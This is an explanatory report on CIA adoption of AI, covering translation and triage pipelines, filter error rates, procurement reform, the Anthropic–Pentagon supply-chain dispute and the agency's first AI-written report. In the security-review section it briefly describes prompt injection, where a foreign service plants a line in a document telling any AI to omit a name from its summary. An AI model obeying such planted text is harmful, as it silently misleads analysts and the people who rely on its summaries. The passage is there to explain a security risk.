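A chatbot that imitates a leader could be good practice for an analyst who has misunderstood how that leader argues, but it is much less useful for predicting what he will do. A leader's speeches contain what he wants people to believe, so a model trained on them might generate promises of peace while the real president was moving tanks to the border. Secret reporting would help, but Ewbank observes that some secrets exist only in the minds of dictators and terrorists, where no chatbot can recover them.

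The CIA could test the chatbot by giving it only material from before a past crisis and asking what the leader would do next. However, the underlying model's training data probably includes accounts of the crisis. A chatbot that correctly "predicted" Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 might only be reproducing those accounts. A fair test would use decisions that leaders made after the developers had finished training the model. The article reports no test results.

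### How a recording becomes a searchable file

The CIA has not published the design of its translation systems either, but such software usually follows similar steps. Suppose the agency has several thousand hours of telephone calls, mostly in Arabic.

The software first finds the speech in a call, separates the speakers and identifies the language. With paper documents, it would instead convert a scanned image into text. Mistakes can begin at this stage, for example when two people switch between Arabic and French mid-sentence and the system expects one language per call.

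Speech recognition software then turns the sound into numbers that describe how loud each pitch is from moment to moment. A model predicts the words from these numbers and from the words it has already written. This context helps when the line is bad, but it also biases the model towards common words, so it may replace an unfamiliar surname or the name of a small village with an ordinary word that sounds similar. Some models also produce whole sentences when there is only silence or background noise.

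A second model translates the transcript into English. If it works only from the text, it can't check a doubtful word against the recording, and it will usually translate a mistranscribed word into fluent English, so the reader sees no sign of the error. Some newer models translate directly from speech, which avoids this problem but may leave no transcript for a linguist to check.

Dialects cause translation errors even when the transcript is correct. The Spanish word *guagua* means "bus" in Cuba but "baby" in Chile. A model can often identify the intended meaning from the rest of the conversation, but a twelve-second call may provide no other context.

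Names can also cause errors in translation and search. The Arabic word *amal* means hope, but it is also a woman's name and the name of a Lebanese political movement, so software can mistranslate "Amal will send the money" as a statement about hope. English spellings of names also vary. Newspapers have written the name of Libya's former ruler as Gaddafi, Qaddafi and Kadafi, and a search for one spelling will miss the others unless the software links them.

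The software then makes the translations searchable. It lists the people, places and dates in each call and converts each passage into a long string of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. This lets analysts search by meaning, which is called semantic search. An analyst who searches for "missile fuel" can find a call about "propellant" even if it contains neither of her words. Two retired CIA executives told the SCSP summit that AI now automates triage and this kind of search.

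Finally, a model scores each call by its relevance to the analysts' questions and ranks the highest-scoring calls first. Developers often train such a model on calls that analysts marked as useful in the past. It will then be good at finding similar calls but may score a new kind of threat too low, because analysts have not yet marked any examples of it.

Code words can defeat the ranking even if every earlier step works. If two smugglers agree to call missiles "melons", a flawless transcript and translation will be about melons, and the model will rank the call near the bottom. To notice the code, a person or program has to connect the call with outside information, which might be that melons are out of season in January, when the delivery is planned, or that one of the smugglers works at a rocket factory.

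Good systems keep a call's recording, transcript and translation together and timestamp each phrase. A linguist can then replay the few seconds that matter, though this doesn't help with calls that nobody opens.

### What a good filter still misses

These figures are illustrative, and the CIA has released nothing comparable about its own systems. Suppose the agency has 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 matter. (A million is realistic. Harding told the round table that a 1,000-page Senate report on Russian election interference drew on a million pages of open-source material.) A filter catches 95 percent of the items that matter and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

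The filter catches 950 of the 1,000 relevant items and misses the other 50. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 irrelevant items, or 9,990, so the analysts receive 10,940 items. About 9 percent of those are relevant.

Even with such low error rates, most of what the filter delivers is irrelevant. Irrelevant items outnumber relevant ones by 999 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large number. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a useless filter that rejected everything would classify about 99.9 percent of items correctly, compared with 99 percent for this one.

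The filter still saves a lot of work. At one minute per item, one full-time analyst would need nearly 16,700 hours, or more than eight years, to read all million items. Reading only the flagged items would take her about 182 hours, or a little over a month of full-time work. Roughly one in every 11 or 12 items she read would be relevant, compared with one in 1,000 without the filter. If the software also ranked the flagged items well, she would find most of the relevant ones early.

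The agency could make the filter stricter or looser by changing the score at which it flags an item. The first and last rows below use equally invented error rates:

| Filter | Items flagged | Share that matters | Relevant items missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 80 percent, wrongly flags 0.1 percent | 1,799 | 44 percent | 200 | 30 hours |
| Original: catches 95 percent, wrongly flags 1 percent | 10,940 | 9 percent | 50 | 182 hours |
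| Loose: catches 99 percent, wrongly flags 5 percent | 50,940 | 2 percent | 10 | 849 hours |

The right setting depends on how much harm a miss would do. An analyst writing about a country's wheat harvest can probably accept the strict filter, since 800 relevant articles are plenty and the 200 she misses are likely to repeat them. For warnings of an attack, the loose filter might be worth the extra 667 hours of reading. But the agency would have to find staff time for that reading, and tired people who have just read 49 irrelevant items may skim past a relevant one.

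False alarms matter even more for the night-time alerts that Weissgold described. With the original filter's error rates, an analyst would drive to the office 11 or 12 times for every alert that mattered. She couldn't decide at home which alerts to ignore, because they can't describe the event. The system would therefore need a much stricter threshold, which would leave more real events unnoticed until someone came in the next morning.

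The 95 percent also has to apply to the whole process, from recording to ranking. If speech recognition, translation and ranking each preserved what mattered in 95 percent of the relevant calls when tested separately, and their errors were independent, about 143 of the 1,000 would not reach an analyst.

Misses are also hard to count. An analyst finds a false alarm when she reads it, but nobody reads the rejected items. The agency could have linguists check a random sample of them, but in this example only 50 of the 989,060 rejected items are misses, so the linguists would have to check about 57,500 to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. They could do better by concentrating on items that scored just below the threshold, although that would not find the conversation about melons.

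This makes claims of success difficult to judge. At the SCSP summit, Wayne McCool, one of the retired CIA executives, argued that scalability and completeness were the true measures of success for AI in analysis. Completeness is a good goal, but measuring it requires knowing how much the system missed. Bajak describes a 2019 project in which AI from the contractor Rhombus Power helped the Defense Intelligence Agency search for Chinese fentanyl traffickers. Compared with human analysts working alone, it found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade. That is an impressive improvement, but we can't tell from these figures how many traffickers both methods missed, or how many of the people identified as suspicious turned out to be innocent.

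The calls the filter misses will also tend to have something in common, such as a rare dialect, a poor line or a private code. If the misses were random, the filter would almost certainly catch at least one of 20 separate calls that mentioned the same planned attack. But if 40 of the 1,000 relevant calls came from one group that spoke in code, the filter could miss all 40 and just 10 others. It would still catch 95 percent of the relevant calls, but none from that group.

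## How the CIA buys AI and moves it from trial to use

Most analysts can't use a filter, even one that misses very little in a trial, until the CIA has bought it, approved it for a classified network and connected it to the files they read. In June 2026 Ratcliffe said that buying and approving new technology had often taken the agency three years or more. He also said that purchases had become much faster, but his figures don't show how much sooner officers get to use what the agency buys.

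### From a requirement to an authority to operate

On 9 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced a new acquisition framework, with central vetting of vendors and a simpler process for authorising software. It promised to shorten the time from defining a requirement to having authority to operate the tool.

A requirement is a statement of what officers need. Suppose a trial has shown that a commercial system reads handwritten Persian well, and an office wants it for all its analysts. The requirement might be that the system run on a top-secret network, transcribe handwritten Persian letters, and get at least 95 percent of the names right. If the office asks only for "AI for Persian documents", it may get a system that reads print but fails on handwriting.

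The agency then vets the company. A start-up with excellent software may have an investor with ties to a foreign government. Those ties hardly matter in a trial on public documents but become a serious concern once the software handles secret ones. If one office checks vendors for the whole agency, a company shouldn't have to answer the same questions each time a new office wants its product.

The contract sets the price, who may see the letters, and how often the supplier must deliver new versions. It can also list uses the supplier forbids. This kind of clause caused a serious dispute in 2026.

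Next, security staff check what the software connects to, whether it keeps copies of what users type, and whether one user can see another's documents. Language models add an unusual risk because they can treat text in a document as an instruction. A foreign service that expected the CIA to obtain a letter could include a line telling any AI system to leave a certain name out of its summary. If the remaining risks are acceptable, a senior official signs an authority to operate, and the tool can go into service. Someone has to test the accuracy of its transcriptions separately, because a secure system can still misread surnames.

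The tool also needs data, but the letters may be in several databases with different owners, and the CIA keeps some of its collections separate for legal reasons. During a trial, an engineer can copy 500 letters into a folder by hand. Daily use adds requirements that a trial can succeed without meeting. The system has to find new letters by itself, check which analysts may read each one, and send the results to the software they already use.

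The February announcement also described separate routes for buying essential capabilities, bringing in prototypes quickly and modernising core systems. It said the CIA would use its "unique authorities" for this, probably a reference to laws such as the CIA Act of 1949, which exempts the agency from some federal spending rules.

### What Ratcliffe's figures measure

According to Ratcliffe, the CIA used to take as long as 24 months on average to acquire new technology for the whole agency, and the security assessment then took at least another nine. At that pace, a language model that the CIA chose in January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, would have reached its officers in October 2025. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months.

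The old process took 33 months, including nine for a security assessment that Ratcliffe counted separately. He did not say whether the new figure of six months includes that assessment. If it doesn't, and the assessment still takes nine months, the total is now 15 months. That is less than half the old figure, but the model would still be more than a year old on arrival. The framework is also meant to shorten security approval, but Ratcliffe gave no new figure for it.

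He also said the CIA had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, "something that previously would have taken several years". That is about three per working day, so many of them were probably small, such as software licences. The six months must have begun before the framework became public, because that happened less than five months before the speech.

The CIA has not published how long typical purchases took before and after the change, and a high number of purchases is not enough to show that each one went faster. An agency that started 800 purchases a year, each taking three years, would complete 400 every six months from the fourth year on, even though every officer would still wait three years.

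Ellis gave similar figures at a cybersecurity conference in September 2026. Otto reports him saying that new technology had taken two to three years on average to bring into use, and that the agency had completed more than 400 purchases within its six-month target. That is good evidence of speed if it means each purchase took less than six months, but not if it means the agency made 400 purchases in a six-month period. If the 400 was a running total, the pace had dropped sharply, because at the earlier rate the CIA would have passed 500 by then.

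All these figures come from the agency itself, and none is a count of AI projects. One project might require three acquisitions, such as servers, a model and a search tool, while another might require none because it uses only software that the agency already owns or has written itself. A second account of Ratcliffe's speech, by MeriTalk, refers to "technology acquisitions", which could include anything from laptops to satellite phones.

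Ratcliffe attributed the faster buying partly to delegating decisions to the lowest possible level, so that the people closest to a problem can decide. An officer who works with Persian letters every day probably knows better than a committee which system reads them best. But two offices that decide separately may buy different systems for the same job, and then neither system can search the other's letters.

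### New offices and a data sprint

The CIA also reorganized its technology offices. Its Directorate of Digital Innovation had handled offensive hacking, open-source intelligence and ordinary computing. Ratcliffe turned it into the Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data services and infrastructure. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, offensive hacking moved to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, and a chief procurement officer, Effie Fragogiannis, leads the acquisition framework. In September, Ellis said the new directorate's purpose was to deliver technology to the workforce "rapidly and efficiently".

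This could help the CIA put AI tools into use, because the directorate no longer has to choose between running a hacking operation and connecting a translation system to a database. It could also slow down some tools, because the people who built software for open-source analysts used to work in the same directorate as the people who ran the networks, and now they may have to ask another part of the agency for help.

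A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. Ratcliffe admitted that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with", because of its security requirements and because its offices had approached the same companies without coordinating. A single contact matters most to small firms, which, unlike Amazon, probably can't afford staff who know whom to call at the CIA. When the framework came out, Ellis said the agency was entering partnerships with both start-ups and industry leaders in AI and other fields, according to Bloomberg Law's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026).

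The reorganisation includes what Ratcliffe called "an aggressive data sprint", meant to make the agency's data easier to find and use. The CIA will standardise data across the agency, connect its holdings better and train officers to use the new tools. Ratcliffe gave no examples of inconsistent data, but it is common in large organisations. For example, one office may write 4 March as 04/03 and another as 03/04. A model that reads both files may conclude that a courier made two trips to Dubai, one in March and one in April, when he made only one. Better models won't reliably fix this, because the digits alone don't show which date the writer meant.

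Ellis said in September that the CIA was already giving officers advanced AI models and expected to find more uses for them as it paired them with real-world data, MeriTalk reported. He also wanted a workforce with a more technical background. In the same speech, he said that AI had cut work that once took hundreds of hours to hours or even minutes, but he was referring to cyberattacks, so the remark does not measure how much time the CIA's analysts save.

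### "The whims of a single company"

Ellis told the April summit that "the whims of a single company" must not limit the CIA's use of AI, and that the agency wanted several vendors so it could keep its freedom to operate. Defense One noted that he did not name the company. But six weeks earlier, the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over limits on the use of its Claude models.

Anthropic had worked closely with the government until then. It says it was the first company to put a frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the government's classified networks, and that it has supported the military since June 2024. In 2025 it announced custom models for classified work that refuse fewer requests involving national security secrets, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

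Anthropic's contracts still prohibited the use of its technology for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Amodei refused, according to a summary of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, as reported in Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label the government more often applies to foreign adversaries, and made the label formal on 3 March.

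The Pentagon argued that it cannot fight a war with software whose maker decides which lawful operations it will support. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fortune (2026) he was alarmed that the software might go down or refuse a request during an operation. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model authorised in classified settings, so it had no replacement. The custom models give this worry some support. If a supplier can train a model to refuse less, it can also train one to refuse more, and officers might find out only when they needed an answer.

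Anthropic replied that it had excluded only two uses and wanted to keep serving the military in all others. It considered the security-risk label legally unsound and a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. The Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms, as customers normally are. Labelling the company a security risk went further, because it also meant telling other contractors not to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

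Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that it was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Both courts could be right, since officials can reasonably fear a supplier and also want to punish it for criticising them.

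Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, based on its record in three earlier cases.

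The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar it from Pentagon work. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so the ruling does not by itself stop the agency from using Claude. Trump's February order did apply to the CIA, but its practical effect soon became unclear. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that by June the White House had suffered a setback over the attempted ban and was keeping quiet while agencies asked for guidance on Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model.

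Buying from several vendors is a sensible response, whoever wins in court, but it takes a lot of work. Each supplier needs vetting, a contract and a security assessment, and different models don't behave in exactly the same way. An instruction that makes one model keep the word "reportedly" in a translation may fail with another, so the agency has to retest every tool with each model it might switch to. Otherwise, it can't rely on its second supplier as a backup. Having several vendors also doesn't help if they all forbid the same use.

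The same concern applies to the computers that run the models. On the day of Ratcliffe's speech, Amazon, which hosted the event, offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work to its cloud. FedScoop reported, citing Amazon, that the CIA would look to use the offer. The credits would make it cheaper to run AI on modern equipment, but an agency with four competing models could still depend on one company for the data centres that run them all.

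### Which models the CIA uses

No account of the speeches by Ellis and Ratcliffe names a model that the CIA uses. The clearest public statement is still Mulchandani's in 2024 that the agency was evaluating and using practically all the leading language models. Claude was plausibly among them, because Anthropic had long been present on classified networks. Fortune reported that Claude had been the only authorised model, but this doesn't show that the CIA used it, because the report was about the Pentagon and the CIA approves software for its own networks.

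The evidence about other intelligence agencies is better. In April 2026, the National Security Agency was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two months later, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so its experience may not match the CIA's, but it shows how quickly an intelligence agency can lose a tool for reasons unrelated to its performance.

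*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) also cites an anonymous official who said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on a test in which Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours. The official did not say which agencies took part. Even if the CIA was one of them, the test would not show which model its analysts use to summarise documents.

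### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI in national security addressed to the CIA's director among others. It makes Ellis's wish for several vendors official policy. It gave the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The stated aim is to close the gap between the AI that the public can use and the AI that national security staff have.

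The Pentagon had already announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system on which their missions depend, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. This directly addresses Michael's fear, but it may conflict with the demand for speed. AI companies often revise their models to fix mistakes and add abilities. If each significant change needs approval, either the CIA will get new versions late or officials will approve them without careful review.

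As far as the law allows, officials must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It names no company. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and evaluation. A CIA office could therefore test such a company's model under an exception and find it the best available, but still be unable to rely on it for long.

Several other provisions could help move AI from trial to use. The directive calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security, shared exchanges of data and models, and a plan for more computing power. With standard tests, the CIA could compare two translation systems without inventing a new trial for each, and might accept another agency's results. The directive also orders a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. The policy must include reporting requirements, but the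 directive does not require agencies to report to the public. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that the directive only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

### How many of the 300 projects reached regular use

No source, including Ratcliffe's speech and Ellis's September remarks, reports how many of the 300 projects became tools that officers use regularly.

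The old timetable suggests that projects needing a major new purchase were unlikely to reach regular use quickly. If the CIA began both a trial and the purchase in January 2025, 24 months of buying and nine months of security assessment would have lasted until October 2027. Under the new six-month goal for buying, a purchase that began in February 2026 would lead to regular use in about May 2027 if the security assessment still took nine months. Projects could have moved much faster if they used software already approved for the CIA's networks or if the agency built them itself on an approved platform.

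Language models probably benefited most from this shortcut. According to MeriTalk, a CIA official named Soong said the agency was trying to turn AI from experimental tools into "reliable capabilities" for daily work, and was building language models and chatbot-style interfaces into analysts' software. A search program first finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval. Once such a system is approved, an office can try it on new documents without buying another model, although it still needs permission to use those documents.

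Soong also wanted to eliminate redundancies, which means some successful trials should end. If four offices have each tested a tool that summarises Chinese news and all four tools work, the CIA may sensibly keep only one. Other good tools won't reach regular use because the vendor has the wrong investor or the data is in the wrong format. So even if the agency revealed that only 30 of the 300 projects had reached regular use, we couldn't conclude that the other 270 had performed badly.

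## The first AI-written intelligence report

All public information about the AI-written report comes from people who heard Ellis mention it or from people who read their accounts. None of these accounts quotes him on the report or gives its topic, its readers or an exact date. SCSP's videos of the summit may include his remarks about it, but they were evidently brief.

### Four descriptions of the same report

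Defense One wrote that the CIA had used AI "to generate" an intelligence report. Politico called it the agency's first "autonomous" one, while SCSP, which hosted the speech, called it "AI-assisted". Eight days later, Semafor wrote that the CIA had used AI to create a report "without human involvement", but later in the same short item it said only that the report "may be" the first of that kind.

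The wording grew stronger as other outlets repeated the story. The Decoder, citing Politico, changed "autonomous" to "fully autonomous". Semafor's item adds nothing about the speech to what Politico had already published, so its phrase is probably an interpretation of "autonomous" rather than separate evidence. By 20 April, UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) described a generative AI system writing the whole report with no human analyst driving the process.

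The differences matter because a report takes several jobs, and a machine can do some of them without doing the rest. Someone or something has to choose the question, select the sources, write the draft, check it and release it. Taken in their ordinary senses, the four descriptions give these jobs to different hands:

| Description | Question | Sources | Draft | Check | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
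| AI used "to generate" it | Unclear | Unclear | AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| "AI-assisted" | Probably a person | Unclear | AI, perhaps with a person | Probably a person | Probably a person |
| "Autonomous" | Probably a person | AI | AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Without human involvement" | AI | AI | AI | AI or nobody | AI |

"Generate" is the most cautious word choice. An officer who gave a chatbot six documents, asked for two pages and then rewrote the opening would have used AI to generate a report. "Autonomous" normally means that the software works without instructions at each step. A driverless taxi is autonomous even though the passenger chooses the destination, and software could likewise write a report autonomously after an officer gave it a question.

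"Without human involvement" can't be literally true, since people at least built the system and connected it to the files. It might mean that nobody touched this report between the start and its release. That is possible but unlikely, because somebody would normally watch a first attempt closely, and somebody did notice that this report was the first and told the deputy director.

The other three descriptions can all fit one event. An officer could ask for a report on a foreign country's new export rules, the software could find the documents and write the text, and the officer could then read it and send it out. That report would be AI-generated, autonomous in the taxi's sense, and AI-assisted in the sense that a person began and ended the job. This is the simplest reading, but it is a guess. A longer version of the Defense One article, on Government Executive's website, says that humans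 would still be "looped into the process", but it is referring to the future AI coworkers.

It is also unclear whether anyone outside the CIA received the report. McCool, one of the retired CIA executives at the summit, said that analysts should experiment broadly without showing unrefined output to policymakers, according to SCSP. If the CIA follows that advice, its first AI-written report may have gone only to a few people inside the agency.

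### Raw report or finished intelligence

No account says that the AI-written report contained key judgments or went to policymakers. Politico's article gives the impression that it was finished intelligence, an analyst's assessment for policymakers, but that impression comes from the order Politico chose. The article opens with the CIA's analytic mission and mentions the report just before saying that AI's role in the agency's analysis will grow.

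There are some signs that it was a raw report, which passes on what a source supplied. Ellis said in the same speech that AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them, which would have been an odd thing to say if a machine had just written a full assessment by itself. A raw report needs little of that kind of thinking. He also spoke of the CIA's "foreign intelligence reporting" on technology, where "reporting" seems to mean reports from collectors.

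The technologist who described the speech for Legal Tech Monitor gave the most specific clue, calling the report "a milestone for the Directorate of Operations", the part of the CIA that runs spies. None of the other accounts mentions the directorate, and neither Ratcliffe in June nor Ellis in September confirmed it. The writer attended the speech, and this would be a strange detail to invent. But he is careless elsewhere, reporting a doubling as a 200 percent increase, and he may have added the directorate himself because people associate the CIA with spies.

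If he is right, the report was probably raw, because that directorate leaves most of the interpreting to analysts. For the scientist's memo about the postponed nuclear test, the software might have read the ten pages, or an officer's notes from the meeting, and drafted the page that tells analysts what the source provided. A batch of stolen documents would be even easier for software to report on, because all the information is already in writing.

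Such a report can expose its source if it leaks, which an assessment seldom does. Suppose the memo mentions that four people attended the meeting at which managers postponed the test. A good summary would keep that detail because it shows how well placed the source is, but in a leaked report it would also give the foreign government four suspects. An experienced collection management officer would remove the detail even though it is true, while a model that developers had tested only for accuracy might leave it in.

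A third possibility is that the report summarised open sources. Osiris had been writing annotated summaries of foreign news since 2023, so Ellis must have meant something that the CIA regards as more than a summary. The difference could be large, or as small as a serial number, a standard heading and a distribution list.

The AI-written document seems somewhat more likely to have been a raw report than an assessment. This conclusion depends on one attendee's clause and on the assumption that Ellis's remarks were consistent with each other, so a little new evidence could overturn it.

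### Whether the 300 projects led to it

Several accounts connect the AI-written report with the 300 projects, but in different words. Defense One mentioned both in one sentence, joined by "and". SCSP wrote that the CIA was managing over 300 projects, "including" the recent generation of the report. UjasusiBlog wrote more definitely that one of the projects had produced it. Particle.news' *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report*, an aggregator's summary, places the report after about 300 pilots, which makes it sound like the result of a long programme of tests.

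Politico's article, by contrast, describes the report near the top and mentions the 300 projects several paragraphs later, as part of a range of tasks "beyond analysis". If Ellis arranged his speech the same way, the report may not have been one of the 300 projects.

Among the sources that make the link, SCSP deserves the most weight because it ran the event and has the recording. But it condensed a whole speech into one paragraph, and the generation of a report is an event, so it fits awkwardly in a list of projects. UjasusiBlog gives no source for its version. It also reports that agency officials declined to identify the topic, model, classification or recipients, but it names no official, and no other account mentions such a refusal.

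The report is quite likely to be at least loosely linked to the 300 projects. The CIA would almost certainly count a new system for writing reports as an AI project, so if the system was running in 2025, it was probably one of the 300. But the CIA may not have needed a special system. It already had generative AI on its top-secret networks by April 2025, and an officer could have produced the report with a general chatbot that had passed its trials long before.

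There is no evidence that testing 300 projects taught the CIA how to produce the report. Ellis mentioned both in the same speech, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. To establish the link, the agency would have to identify a pilot that drafted reports, say what its testers found, and confirm that the same tool wrote this one. Even then, most of the other projects might have contributed nothing, since a program that finds duplicate names in travel records, for example, doesn't help a model write.

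Later speeches have not cleared this up. Ratcliffe spent much of his June address on technology and said that "only people can decide which path to follow", but he did not mention the report. In September Ellis said that AI can help analysts find patterns and connect information in large sets of intelligence, but Otto's account has nothing about the report either. No public statement appears to identify the report's topic, the model that wrote it, its readers or anyone who reviewed it. The CIA has not said whether it has produced a second one.

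### How a language model can write a report

The CIA has not disclosed its method, but systems that write reports from a collection of documents are common elsewhere, and most follow similar steps. In a hypothetical case, an officer wants to know whether a foreign government has begun to restrict exports of gallium, a metal used in some computer chips.

The question must also specify a period, the kinds of documents to search, and roughly what counts as a restriction before software can do much with it. The officer can type these details in, or the software can run the same query every night and begin a report whenever it finds something new. In the second case, a person chose the question, perhaps months ago, but nobody decided to write that particular report.

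In the next step, retrieval, a search program may pass the model only 40 passages from two million documents. If the search misses a customs notice, the notice cannot appear in the report. When twelve newspapers reprint one news agency's story, the copies can fill twelve of the 40 places and look like twelve sources, so good systems remove near-duplicates first.

The model then extracts claims from the passages and records who made each one, when, and where it appears. One entry might be a trade ministry notice saying that exporters need licences from 1 May. Another might be a port worker's statement that two shipments left on 6 May without licences. Listing the claims separately makes the conflict between them easy to see. Typical mistakes at this stage are small, such as recording an article's date as the date of the event, or including a rumour but omitting the ministry's denial.

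To produce a draft, the model turns the list into prose in the required format and attaches a source to each sentence. It might write, "The government has required licences for gallium exports since 1 May, but enforcement is uneven." The first half restates the notice, but the second is a judgment about a whole country based on one port worker and two shipments. A raw report would have included only what the port worker claimed. Software can turn a raw report into an assessment by adding a few words like these, and a hurried reader may not notice the change.

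A citation check can catch part of this. A second program, often another language model, checks whether the passage cited for each sentence supports it. If the draft says that the rules expire in June and the notice gives no such date, the sentence fails, and the system rewrites or deletes it. A strict checker would also flag "enforcement is uneven". But the check doesn't establish whether the ministry's notice is genuine or the port worker is honest, and it won't find an important fact that the draft left out.

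McCool and Frost, the retired CIA executives, discussed some of these difficulties in *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, an Intel at the Edge podcast episode. One was whether an intelligence product can cite AI as a source at all. The simplest solution is to cite the notice and the port worker, and treat the model as the tool that found them. They also discussed repeatability. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a slightly different report on a second run, and a reviewer may be unable to reproduce a doubtful sentence. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a new version of the model can still change the result.

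Release is technically the easiest step. The system adds a classification marking and a list of recipients, and then either an officer approves the report or the software sends it.

The same software could therefore fit any of the descriptions of the CIA's report. If an officer asks the question, cuts weak claims, edits the draft and approves it, the report is AI-assisted. If a nightly query starts the process and the system sends the result automatically, no human takes part after setup. The model's abilities may be the same in both cases, so "autonomous" may describe what the CIA allows the system to do more than it describes the technology.

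A system like this could also record who did what. An article in The Cipher Brief points out that the finished document usually leaves out an analyst's most important work, such as the alternatives she considered and the biases she weighed. AI tools can record those steps, and the article suggests that the searchable record could replace the document as the main product. If the CIA kept a log of how its first AI-written report was produced, that log would answer most of the questions about the report.

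Four months before Ellis's speech, *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposed a bigger change than a single AI-written report. Collection, analysis and dissemination would run at the same time instead of one after another. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and her co-authors worked on strategy in the agency's digital directorate. They gave their own views, not the CIA's, and said their idea relied on substantial advances in AI.

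### A false report about a Chinese ship

The best-documented case of an American analyst producing a report in roughly this way comes from the military, and the report was false. The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how it circulated in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

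*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot's answer drew on both public sources and classified intercepts, and it was wrong about what the ship carried. The analyst then had AI rewrite that answer in the usual format of an intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

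CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Some details may be wrong, but the overall account is specific and quite believable.

This report was AI-assisted rather than autonomous by any ordinary definition, since a person asked the question and circulated the answer. That person's involvement did not help, because nobody compared the conclusion with the evidence until the operation was under way. A person's presence matters much less than whether that person opened the sources, so it would be a mistake to find SCSP's description of the CIA's report reassuring and Semafor's alarming.

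The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Most officers would treat a recognizable chatbot answer with some suspicion, but Schuler notes that the familiar report format apparently made the flawed analysis look as if trained people had worked on it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, similarly warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may then pass the mistake on when they share their work.

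Nothing connects this case to the CIA, and it doesn't suggest that the agency's report was false. The CIA may have checked every line of it. One command's practices are also weak evidence of the CIA's because, according to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

### Machine-generated products at the geospatial agency

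Ellis's claim to a "first" covers only the CIA. Defense One specifies that the agency had used AI in this way for the first time "in its history". Semafor's headline omits that limit and says the CIA created the "first intelligence report written without humans". Another American agency had announced something very similar ten months earlier.

In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said at another SCSP event that his agency was circulating intelligence generated entirely by machines. He was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures and makes maps. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the agency puts a frame around each of these products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. Whitworth said this tells readers that the product has "not been touched by human hands". He wanted military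 commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

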